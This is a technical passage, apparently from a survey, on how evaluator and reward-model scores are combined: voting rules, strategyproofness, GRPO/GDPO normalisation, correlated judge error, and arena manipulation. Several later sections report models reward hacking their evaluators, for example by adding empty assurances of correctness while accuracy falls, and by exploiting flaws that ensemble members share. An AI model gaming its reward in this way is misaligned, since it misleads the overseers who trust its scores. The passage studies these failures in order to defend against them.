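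C can't exaggerate under the Borda count, which uses only the order. Instead it buries Q, R's strongest rival, by ranking it last, and Q loses two points. In the majority contests, Q still beats R and R beats P, but P now beats Q. Q is therefore no longer the Condorcet winner, and a rule based on majority contests needs a way to break the cycle.

Agreement with the panel is a poor way to catch C. After C's false report, its rank correlation is 0 with A and −0.4 with B, an average of −0.2. B's average is lower, at −0.3, so someone looking for the evaluator that agrees least with the others would suspect B, even though B reported honestly.

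### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if it never rewards an evaluator for misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use no chance and name one winner for every possible set of rankings. Such a rule can be strategyproof only if one evaluator dictates the result or fewer than three items can win. Allan Gibbard's version also covers procedures without chance that don't use rankings, so asking for scores instead does not avoid the problem.

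With only two answers, a majority vote is strategyproof, because an evaluator can't get a better result by voting for the answer it ranks lower. The theorem also applies only to rules that handle every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't rule out strategyproof rules when preferences are restricted.

The theorem proves only that profitable lies exist, not that they are common or easy to find. B and C needed some idea of the other judges' reports to know which lie would work. Researchers once hoped that some rules would be safe because successful lies would be hard to compute, but Goibert and colleagues point to later work showing that the computation is usually easy in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are less open to manipulation, such as those that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists.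 That advice has limits, because an evaluator can lie in a way that leaves no Condorcet winner, as C did.

### When a median makes honesty pay

Suppose three judges have to agree on one score for an answer, and they think it deserves 40, 60 and 90. Each judge likes the agreed score less the further it is above or below its own, so their preferences are single-peaked.

If all three judges report honestly, the mean is 63.3. The third judge can raise it to 66.7 by reporting 100, and the middle judge can lower it to 60 by reporting 50. The median of the honest reports is 60. The third judge gains nothing by reporting 100 instead of 90, because both are above the median. It can change the result only by reporting less than 60, which moves the result further from 90. Likewise, the first judge can change the result only by reporting more than 60, which moves the result further from its own score.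 The median already equals the middle judge's score. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) traces the general result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work.

Converting scores to a common scale first can bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose a judge thinks four answers deserve 70, 60, 55 and 50. Min-max scaling to a range of 0 to 100 turns these into 100, 50, 25 and 0. If the other two judges' converted scores for the last answer are 30 and 80, its median is 30, although the first judge thinks it deserves 50. If that judge lowers its report for the third answer from 55 to 30, its converted scores become 100, 75, 0 and 50, and the last answer's median rises to 50. The incentive comes from the conversion, which changes what an honest report means, so the judge has to lie about one answer to express its opinion of another. Lying is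 worthwhile if the judge cares enough about the last answer to accept the distortion in its other scores.

If the answer with the highest median wins, a judge can change the result by lowering a rival's median, even without any conversion. In the running example, R has a median z-score of 0.73, which is B's own score for R, and Q has a median of 0.20. If B reports 10 for Q and 1 for everything else, R's median falls to −0.20 and Q wins.

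### Mehestan: a limit for each voter

A median also gives little protection when most evaluators skip most items. If only one evaluator has scored an item, that score is the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different guarantee, that removing any one evaluator's scores changes each item's result by at most a chosen amount, *L*. A group of *F* malicious evaluators can then change an item's result by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median provides this guarantee.

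Their method, Mehestan, also has to put voters on a common scale, since one voter may have seen only good items and another only bad ones. It works in four steps:

1. Rescale each voter's scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. For every two voters who gave different scores to the same two items, compare the size of the gaps. A robust mean of these ratios sets how far to stretch each voter's scores.
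3. Compare the stretched scores on shared items in the same way to set how far to shift each voter's scores.
4. Combine the converted scores for each item with a median that is pulled towards zero.

The last step chooses the value *z* that minimises

*z²/(2ℓ) + Σⱼ |z − yⱼ|*

where *yⱼ* is voter *j*'s converted score and *ℓ* is *L*/7. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can pull against it with only a fixed force. If *ℓ* is 0.1, a lone voter cannot raise an item above 0.1, whatever score that voter gives. Eight voters who all give 0.8 can raise it to 0.8. The limit is *L*/7 instead of *L* because a voter also influences how Mehestan converts other people's scores, and all these effects together must stay within *L*.

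The robust mean in the second and third steps limits extreme values, but the limits widen as more people vote. With enough voters it becomes an ordinary mean, which lets Mehestan recover a shared scale exactly. Methods that link voters through a few chosen reference items usually don't guarantee the same protection, because one voter may change which items are used as references and make the results jump suddenly.

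The guarantee needs many voters. If everyone's scores come from the same true scores, apart from each voter's own shift and stretch, Mehestan recovers those true scores when every item has more than

*(8/L) × (largest gap between items / smallest nonzero gap)²*

voters. Every two voters must also have at least two items in common to which both gave different scores. If A's 90, 60, 50 and 20 were the true scores, the largest gap would be 70 and the smallest 10. With *L* set to 0.1, each answer would need more than 3,920 voters. A panel of three judges is nowhere near that, and a larger *L* would reduce the number only by weakening the protection.

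This number is sufficient but not always necessary. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items, and Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters had scored enough of the items. Min-max scaling followed by a median did not recover them, even with more scores. But when scores were very sparse, the simpler method did better because voters shared too few items for Mehestan to work well. Setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest and improved it considerably when some were malicious. The honest voters in these simulations had no real disagreements, and the malicious ones all submitted the same random scores, so neither group was very realistic.

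Mehestan limits how much a voter can gain by lying but doesn't remove the incentive. The paper leaves open whether honest voting is ever a voter's best strategy.

### Human feedback used for training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards responses preferred by the people who compare them, called labellers. Some labellers may want to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labellers who each care about a different feature of a response, such as detail and warmth. Response X has half a unit of each. Response Y has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers report honestly, training favours X, which gives them a total benefit of 1, against 0.75 for Y. But if the labeller who values detail also pretends to dislike warmth as much as the other likes it, their reports on warmth cancel and training favours Y. The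 dishonest labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

One strategic labeller can do much more harm than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case for an existing training method that tries to maximise average benefit. In it, one labeller who disagrees with all the others claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, and the average benefit falls almost to zero, although a good result was available.

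Labellers have this power partly because they can misrepresent how strongly they feel. The training method infers this strength from how consistently they choose one kind of response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labellers' choices are fully consistent, they can lie only about which response they prefer, and the trained model approaches the result of a strategyproof vote on each issue separately. The remaining difference is small when labellers are decisive about every question that matters when the model is used.

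Without further assumptions, full protection can greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeller, who may disagree with everyone else, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

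Their alternative, the pessimistic median, leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeller's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much that labeller values each feature. It then takes the median value of each feature across labellers and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within those margins. A labeller who exaggerates the value of a feature can't move its median far, just as the judge who wanted 90 couldn't raise the result by reporting 100.

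The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d/n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. It also depends on how well that labeller's comparisons cover every behaviour the model could learn, not just the best one, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

If everyone is honest, the loss in average benefit is at most of the order of

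*√(d/k) + k√(d/n)*

leaving out logarithms and the terms for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second part comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labellers. Keeping it constant with ten times as many labellers takes 100 times as many comparisons from each. Even if all the labellers want exactly the same thing, this bound is *k* times as large as the bound for a single labeller.

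These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Each labeller's benefit must be a weighted sum of known features, and the model must be able to adjust every feature independently. In practice it often can't, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The first part of the loss also shrinks only if the median of people's preferences approaches the mean, as it does when preferences are spread symmetrically. In the Pell Grant example, the mean effect of mentioning the grant is a gain of 3.2 points but the median is a loss of 1, and recruiting more labellers from the same population would not make the two converge.

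## Combining reward models used for training or selection

When a developer trains a model on a panel's combined score, or samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, answers that the panel overrates become more common. This doesn't happen when the panel only grades finished answers. In training and selection, it therefore matters more which reward dominates the total and which errors the evaluators share.

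### Normalizing before or after adding rewards

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, the model writes a group of several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is the z-score of its reward within that group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Developers who use several rewards usually add them and then normalize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a response can then get no extra credit for meeting a second goal. Its example uses a group of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are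 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them together. The second response's advantage is then 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both. A final step rescales the totals across the batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards but still gives the two cases different advantages.

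The order of the steps matters even more when the rewards have different scales. Suppose P, Q, R and S form one group and A, B and C supply the rewards. The table compares the resulting advantages, with each row rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Method | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize (GRPO) | **1.24** | 0.32 | −0.03 | −1.53 |
| Normalize, then add (GDPO) | −0.33 | 0.60 | **1.19** | −1.45 |
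| Average win rate | −0.22 | **1.09** | 0.65 | −1.53 |
| Floored geometric mean | −0.95 | 0.71 | **1.25** | −1.02 |

Because A's scale is the widest, adding first would train the model to write more answers like P, which B ranks last. The other three methods would make P less likely.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the right format. Over five runs, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. On competition mathematics, it raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

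Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. In the example with two responses, this also gives the cases different advantages, 0.5 and 1. But in the tool-calling test, the model trained this way matched GDPO on correctness and failed to learn the format, probably because the correctness reward had the wider scale.

GDPO can give the same advantage to responses that earn different rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses each have a total reward of 1, but two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The two sets of normalized rewards cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO would make them nonzero.

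### What each conversion loses

Z-scores lose the size of the differences within a group. In a group of two, any two different scores become −0.71 and 0.71, however close they were, so GDPO reduces to a majority vote among the rewards. If the group contained only Q and R, Q would get the positive advantage because A and B score it higher, whereas R gets the highest advantage in the group of four.

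Standardizing rewards within a group magnifies rare differences during training. If only one response in a group of 16 earns a yes-or-no reward, its advantage on that reward is 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each successful response when half the group earns it. The larger advantage helps when the reward measures a difficult goal, but hurts when the single success is a reward model's mistake.

The published results for per-reward z-scores are good. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with two rewards: a checklist of whether the image followed the prompt, and PickScore, which mostly reflected how attractive the image was. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. These figures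 use the same two rewards as the training did, but the combination also did better than a plain weighted sum in separate pairwise comparisons.

Quantile clipping limits extreme scores. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) set any reward below the 20th percentile of past rewards to 0 and any above the 80th to 1, and scale the rest in proportion. If those percentiles were 1 and 3 for reward model C, its 4.5 for R would become 1, and so would a faulty score of 45. A 3.5 would also become 1, so clipping cannot separate responses near the top of the range, where best-of-K selection has to choose. The problem grows during training if the model improves and most of its new responses score above the old 80th percentile. Wu and Lu clip the feedback given to a program that picks one reward model for each comparison, so their results do not show how well clipping works when developers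 add several rewards together.

Using a response's win rate within its group as its reward caps the influence of each reward model, but four nearly identical responses can then produce advantages as large as four very different ones. Some preference-training methods also ignore the size of score differences. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest-scoring image for each prompt as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, however close their scores are.

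A geometric mean makes it harder for a high score on one reward to compensate for a low score on another. ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses one to train a model that arranges products, videos and livestreams in a shopping feed. It applies min-max scaling to each reward within the group, raises any value below a floor of 0.0001 to that floor, and computes

*reward = Πᵥ (Rᵥ)^(wᵥ)*

where *Rᵥ* is the scaled reward for goal *v* and the weights *wᵥ* add up to 1. With equal weights, P's scaled rewards of 1, 0.0001 and 0.14 give a geometric mean of 0.02, although their ordinary mean is 0.38. R gets 0.72 and Q gets 0.55.

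This gives every evaluator something close to a veto, which makes sense when each reward measures a different requirement, such as accuracy and safety. It makes less sense when A, B and C are all meant to measure the same quality, since B's low score for P may be an error. Min-max scaling makes the veto harsher because it sets each reward's lowest score to the floor, even if that response is only slightly worse than the rest. The result then depends heavily on the floor's value. Raising the floor to 0.01 would increase P's reward from 0.02 to 0.11.

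The ByteDance team compared the three methods by how much they raised the reward models' predictions over those for the existing system's feeds:

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | **14.9%** | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| Floored geometric mean | 7.7% | **31.3%** | **28.7%** |

The results varied considerably over the three days of evaluation, and the team does not claim that their ranking is statistically significant. The results are also predictions by the reward models that supplied the training signal. If those models share an error, the predictions can rise without any real improvement.

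### How many evaluators a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple model of shared error. Suppose the evaluators' scores are already on a common scale. For a fixed prompt, evaluator *j*'s score for response *a* is

*rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a)*

Here *q(a)* is the response's true quality. The offset *bⱼ* is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cannot change which response wins. The error *eⱼ(a)* varies with the response and averages zero over the responses the model might write. If every evaluator overrates confident-sounding answers, that bias is part of the error.

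Suppose there are *J* evaluators, each error has variance *σ²*, and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of *J* variances and *J(J − 1)* covariances, divided by *J²*:

*(Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²) / J² = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)r) / J*

The average error of *n* independent evaluators would have a variance of *σ²/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

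*n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)*

| Average error correlation | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 20 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, quadrupling the panel from five to 20 increases its effective size by less than a quarter of an evaluator. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.25 have a larger effective size than any number with a correlation of 0.5.

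### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Developers often treat disagreement within a panel as a sign that its score is unreliable. To see when this works, split each error into a part *c* that all the evaluators share and a part *uⱼ* that belongs to evaluator *j* alone. If these parts are independent, the variance of the panel's average error is

*Var(c) + Var(u)/J*

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around the panel's mean, is

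*(J − 1)/J · Var(u)*

The shared part does not appear in the second formula, because it moves every score by the same amount. Disagreement therefore measures only the errors that averaging reduces. (This assumes equal offsets, since differences between the offsets also produce disagreement.)

A panel whose members disagree more can have a more accurate average score, even if its members are individually no more accurate. Suppose two panels have five members each, and every member has an error variance of 10. In the first panel, the shared part of the error has a variance of 9 and the individual part has a variance of 1. The expected disagreement is 0.8, and the error of the panel's average score has a variance of 9.2. In the second panel, the errors are entirely individual, so the expected disagreement is 8 and the error of the average score has a variance of 2.

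No statistic computed from the evaluators' scores alone can separate a real difference in quality from a bias they all share. Suppose every evaluator scores the longer of two answers 10 points higher. The scores would be the same whether the longer answer is 10 points better or the two are equally good and every evaluator overrates the longer one by 10 points.

The general proof takes the same step for all responses at once. It adds *h(a)*, any function of the response that averages zero, to the true quality *q(a)* and subtracts it from each error *eⱼ(a)*. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so *h(a)* cancels and every score stays the same. The errors also still average zero. Any statistic computed from the scores therefore has the same value in both cases, even though the shared errors differ.

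The proof applies to correlations, disagreement and the reliability weights estimated without labels. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst can either measure quality from outside the panel or make an assumption about the form of the errors that rules out one explanation.

### How selection magnifies errors

When a panel's average score decides best-of-K selection, the winner is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be a response that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound both the expected overstatement of the winner's quality and the expected loss compared with the best response available:

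*overstatement ≤ b̄ + √(2v log K)*

*loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v log K)*

Here *b̄* is the average offset and *log* is the natural logarithm. If the errors are normally distributed, *v* is the variance of the panel's average error.

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the *K* errors. Writing *zₖ* for the panel's average error on response *k*, we have, for any positive *λ*,

*E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) log Σₖ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2*

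Minimizing the right-hand side over *λ* gives √(2*v* log *K*). The winner's quality plus its error must be at least the best response's quality plus that response's error, so the loss of quality is at most the largest error minus the smallest. This gives the factor of two.

The bound requires errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The responses do not have to be independent. The developer may even choose later responses after seeing earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and meet the tail condition given everything seen so far. Training can easily stop the errors from averaging zero, because it moves the model towards responses that the panel overrates.

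Suppose five evaluators each have a normal error with a standard deviation of 10 points and an average correlation of 0.5, so that *v* is 60. If we ignore the offset, the overstatement is at most 12.9 points for four responses, 18.2 for 16 and 25.8 for 256. Using 20 evaluators instead of five lowers the bound for 16 responses only to 17.1. Making the five evaluators' errors independent would lower it to 10.5.

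The typical effects are smaller than these upper bounds. In simulations with normal errors and 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and *K*, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

Developers usually train with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the penalty's strength, *λ*, plays a role like that of *K*. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the known result that the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by *exp(reward/λ)*, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward overrates a response by 1, the odds of producing it rather than an equally good, correctly rated response are multiplied by about 7 when *λ* is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when *λ* is 0.1.

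Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging *n* reward models shrinks the gap between the trained model's true reward and the ideal in proportion to 1/√*n*. They assume that the reward models are drawn independently and are right on average, which rules out shared error, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

Converting the scores to ranks does not help with shared error either. It limits the influence of a single faulty reward model, but if every model scores a worse response above a better one, every model also ranks the worse response higher. The Borda count, the Kemeny ranking and any other rule that respects unanimity must then place the worse response above the better one.

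### Measured panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly language models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and a larger panel with the same average correlation would be worth at most about 2.6. Five judges were already worth 1.96.

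The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two related tasks, the panel's effective sizes were 2.35 and 2.48, and the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

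Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy and fitting Dawid–Skene error tables closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even when these methods could use the correct answers.

Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, and a narrow human majority may be a poor standard for what is correct. If 51 of 100 people choose one answer and all the models choose the other, all the models count as wrong. Kohli estimated that differences in how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main task, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. Also, the best judge can be identified only in hindsight.

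Afrin and Shihab found an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models. They measured errors against another learned model, whose mistakes can make the reward models' errors look more correlated than they are. In a second test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five evaluators gave a correct one 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than the evaluators did individually on average. Perfect selection would have found a correct answer 36.7% of the time.

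No other rule for combining the five evaluators was reliably better than the plain average. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting evaluators based on the correlations between their errors each led to a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. With only 120 problems and so few correct answers, the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

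### Training against an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab summarise earlier studies of reward-model ensembles. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its error, and that using it to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. Coste and colleagues then reported that ensembles often reduce over-optimization, in which the reward rises while true quality falls. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward-model training begins, but that training against the ensemble can still exploit failures that all members share.

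In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained with the correct answers.

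With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward rose. Because the rewards were logarithms of probabilities, averaging them was equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a low probability from one evaluator could have sharply reduced a response's reward. The method still failed because the model learned forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

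Training on an ensemble can still give better results than training on a single reward model. *OneTrans-GSR* compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three and tested both approaches on real shoppers. The single reward model led to a higher predicted gain in sales value (33.7% against 28.7%), but actual sales per user rose by only 1.41%, compared with 2.63% for the ensemble. The three reward models had different starting points and trained on different parts of the data. The ensemble also subtracted a small penalty for disagreement among them, and the test did not measure how much each change contributed.

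Averaging reward models works best when their biases point in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues used nine reward models to train two models that fill in missing parts of images. One reward model, HPSv2, gave higher scores to bright and vivid images, and another, PickScore, gave higher scores to plainer ones. On the main benchmark, GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the version of one image model trained with PickScore and the version of the other trained with HPSv2. A simple ensemble came a close second both times, so it was a safe choice for a developer who did not know which reward model suited the task. The ensemble still suffered from reward hacking, and Yuan and colleagues developed a calibrated version to reduce it.

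Adding reward models can also make the result worse than using a good one alone. Wu and Lu labelled training comparisons by a majority vote of four reward models. On all five benchmarks, the resulting model scored below the one trained with the best single reward model for that benchmark.

### Measuring shared error with two anchors

Subtracting an outside anchor's value from the panel's average score leaves *ē − η₁* plus a constant offset, where *ē* is the panel's average error and *η₁* is the anchor's error, which would be zero if the anchor were perfect. When the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, so a panel with an error variance of 60 appears to have one of 100 if the anchor's error variance is 40. The extra 40 looks exactly like an error the evaluators share, because the analyst has subtracted the same faulty value from every evaluator's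 score.

A second anchor with error *η₂* solves this problem. The covariance between *ē − η₁* and *ē − η₂* equals the variance of *ē* if the three errors are uncorrelated with one another. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 however noisy the anchors were.

The assumption fails if an anchor shares the panel's bias. For example, if both anchors are language models that overrate long answers as much as the panel does, subtracting either one cancels the bias, and the panel looks more accurate than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. They found that the rank correlation between two learned anchors from different families was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one measured quality poorly on the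 open-ended prompts.

Using two anchors also requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for best-of-K selection that uses the anchors to estimate the panel's error variance. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and a precise one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

Anchors can also supply part of the training signal. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their self-evaluated training, but showed the evaluator the correct answer in some of its prompts. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and fell slightly but did not collapse when 1% did. They tested this on problems with exact answers, so it may not work as well where the anchor itself is a matter of opinion.

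### Adding different evaluators and modelling known biases

Choosing judges from different sources reduces shared error only if their mistakes differ. Company names are a weak guide to whether they do, since Kohli's seven model families still had an average error correlation of 0.391. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so it helps to measure them on labelled items before choosing a panel.

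Adding one evaluator with independent errors can improve a panel more than adding any number of similar ones. Suppose a developer adds to Kohli's nine judges an evaluator whose errors have the same variance as theirs but are uncorrelated with them. If the developer weights it optimally against the average of the nine, the effective panel size rises from 2.18 to 3.18. In a plain average of all ten, it rises only to 2.62, because the new evaluator has a tenth of the weight. Finding the optimal weights requires estimating the correlations between errors, which again requires labels or anchors.

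Another approach is to model the biases. *From Many Voices to One* introduces CARE, a method that assumes judges' scores depend on a hidden quality variable and on hidden confounders, such as response length. A few factors that affect many judges produce a simple overall pattern in the correlations between judges' scores, while a direct link between two judges affects only a few correlations. CARE separates the two patterns, then divides the overall one into quality and confounders. It reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. The full paper, *CARE* (2026), also describes how to interpret the confounders by comparing them with observable features such as length, style and readability.

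CARE gets around the identification limit by assuming that there are few confounders, that there are few direct links between judges, and that the analyst can tell which hidden factor is quality. It also assumes that the judges' relative sensitivities to a confounder differ from their relative sensitivities to quality. If each judge rewards 100 extra words as much as one unit of quality, length and quality leave the same pattern in the scores, and no amount of data can separate them. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, CARE found correct answers 9.2% of the time, which was not reliably different from the plain average's 10.0%.

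When a developer already suspects a confounder, such as length, the simplest correction is to estimate how much scores rise with length and subtract that amount. This assumes that length is unrelated to quality. If longer answers are more complete, the correction penalizes them for it, and deciding how much to subtract requires labels.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses vetoes for exploits that its developers have already found. When they trained an image model on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the images got worse. They therefore had a language model look for known problems, such as garbled text that the user had not requested. If it finds one, any positive preference reward for the image becomes zero, while a negative reward stays unchanged. An image without the problem gets no extra reward, so the image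 model cannot raise its reward merely by passing this check.

Some problems can be detected only by comparing an image with the original model's output. To detect excessive photorealism, for example, the language model compares the new image with one that the original model made from the same prompt. This check applies only if the realism conflicts with what the user requested. The vetoes, together with separate normalization and the other rewards, helped raise the image generator FLUX.2-dev's score on a public leaderboard by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. The developers still had to find each exploit before they could write a veto for it.

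## How contestants can game each method

Like evaluators, contestants (the people whose work is being judged) can distort a combined result. They can enter extra answers, or add features that judges like but that don't improve the answers. On a public leaderboard, they or their supporters can also choose prompts and cast votes.

### Copies and junk entries

Q was the Borda winner until T and U, two slightly worse copies of R, were added. R then beat Q by 12 points to 11. Adding only one copy would have tied Q and R at 9 points each.

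For every judge who prefers an answer to a rival, each copy of that answer gains it one point on the rival. P starts three points behind Q, and only A prefers P to Q, so P needs four copies to win, by 16 to 15. No number of copies can put S ahead of Q, because all three judges prefer Q to S.

Adding copies of R shrinks R's lead over Q on summed z-scores from 1.09 to about 0.75, because the copies widen the spread of C's scores and narrow the spread of A's and B's.

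Z-scores can be gamed with a junk entry that inflates one evaluator's standard deviation. Suppose someone who wants Q to win submits an entry that A scores 55, B scores 5 and C scores −20. The entry is exactly average for A and B, so it barely changes their z-scores. But it raises C's standard deviation from 1.35 to 8.98, which shrinks C's preference for R over Q from 1.86 standard deviations to 0.28. A and B together prefer Q by 0.86, so Q now wins by 1.92 to 1.34. Any score from C below about −4.4 would also make Q win, and a broken answer could get such a score by accident. Treating every score from C below 0 as 0 would keep R in first place.

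| Method | Original winner | With two copies of R | With the junk entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | P | P | P |
| Summed z-scores | R | R | **Q** |
| Min-max scaling | R | R | **Q** |
| Borda count | Q | **R** | Q |
| Majority contests | Q | Q | Q |

Neither trick works on scores calibrated to a fixed outside standard, such as the 40 out of 100 that past labels gave Q. The developer has to fix the conversion beforehand, because refitting it to data that include the new entries would let contestants influence it. Neither trick works on raw means either, but they still give more weight to the judge with the widest scale.

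### Manipulating an arena

LMArena, now called Arena, is the best known of several arenas, where visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Its Bradley-Terry ranking roughly follows the Borda count, so it probably has the same weaknesses.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. They picked each model in turn and simulated attempts to raise its rank:

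| Manipulation | Who could do it | Most that the simulation added | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | Voters | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Added models | Anyone who can enter models | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | Voters | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Added models and chosen prompts | Both together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Voters can help a favoured model even in comparisons that don't include it, by lowering a close rival's score. With the most effective voting strategy, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places and eight could enter the top five. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

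Adding models usually raised the favoured model by one to seven places, although one model jumped from 19th to fourth. The most useful model to copy is one that loses to the favoured model but beats that model's rivals, as T and U do in C's ranking. A voter can also help the favoured model without voting dishonestly, by choosing prompts in a subject or language in which it does well. In the simulation, adding votes on Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. Grouping prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics gave boosts of up to 14 places, so watching for unusual languages alone can't solve the problem.

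The 45-place boost is an extreme case, since only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. The models that were easiest to move had many others scoring just above them, so a small rise in score moved them up several places.

Fleisig and colleagues also looked for unintended effects. Including or excluding one developer's family of models moved other models by up to four places. For example, one Gemma model ranked two places higher when other models from Google's Gemma family were included. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some but not all of these shifts.

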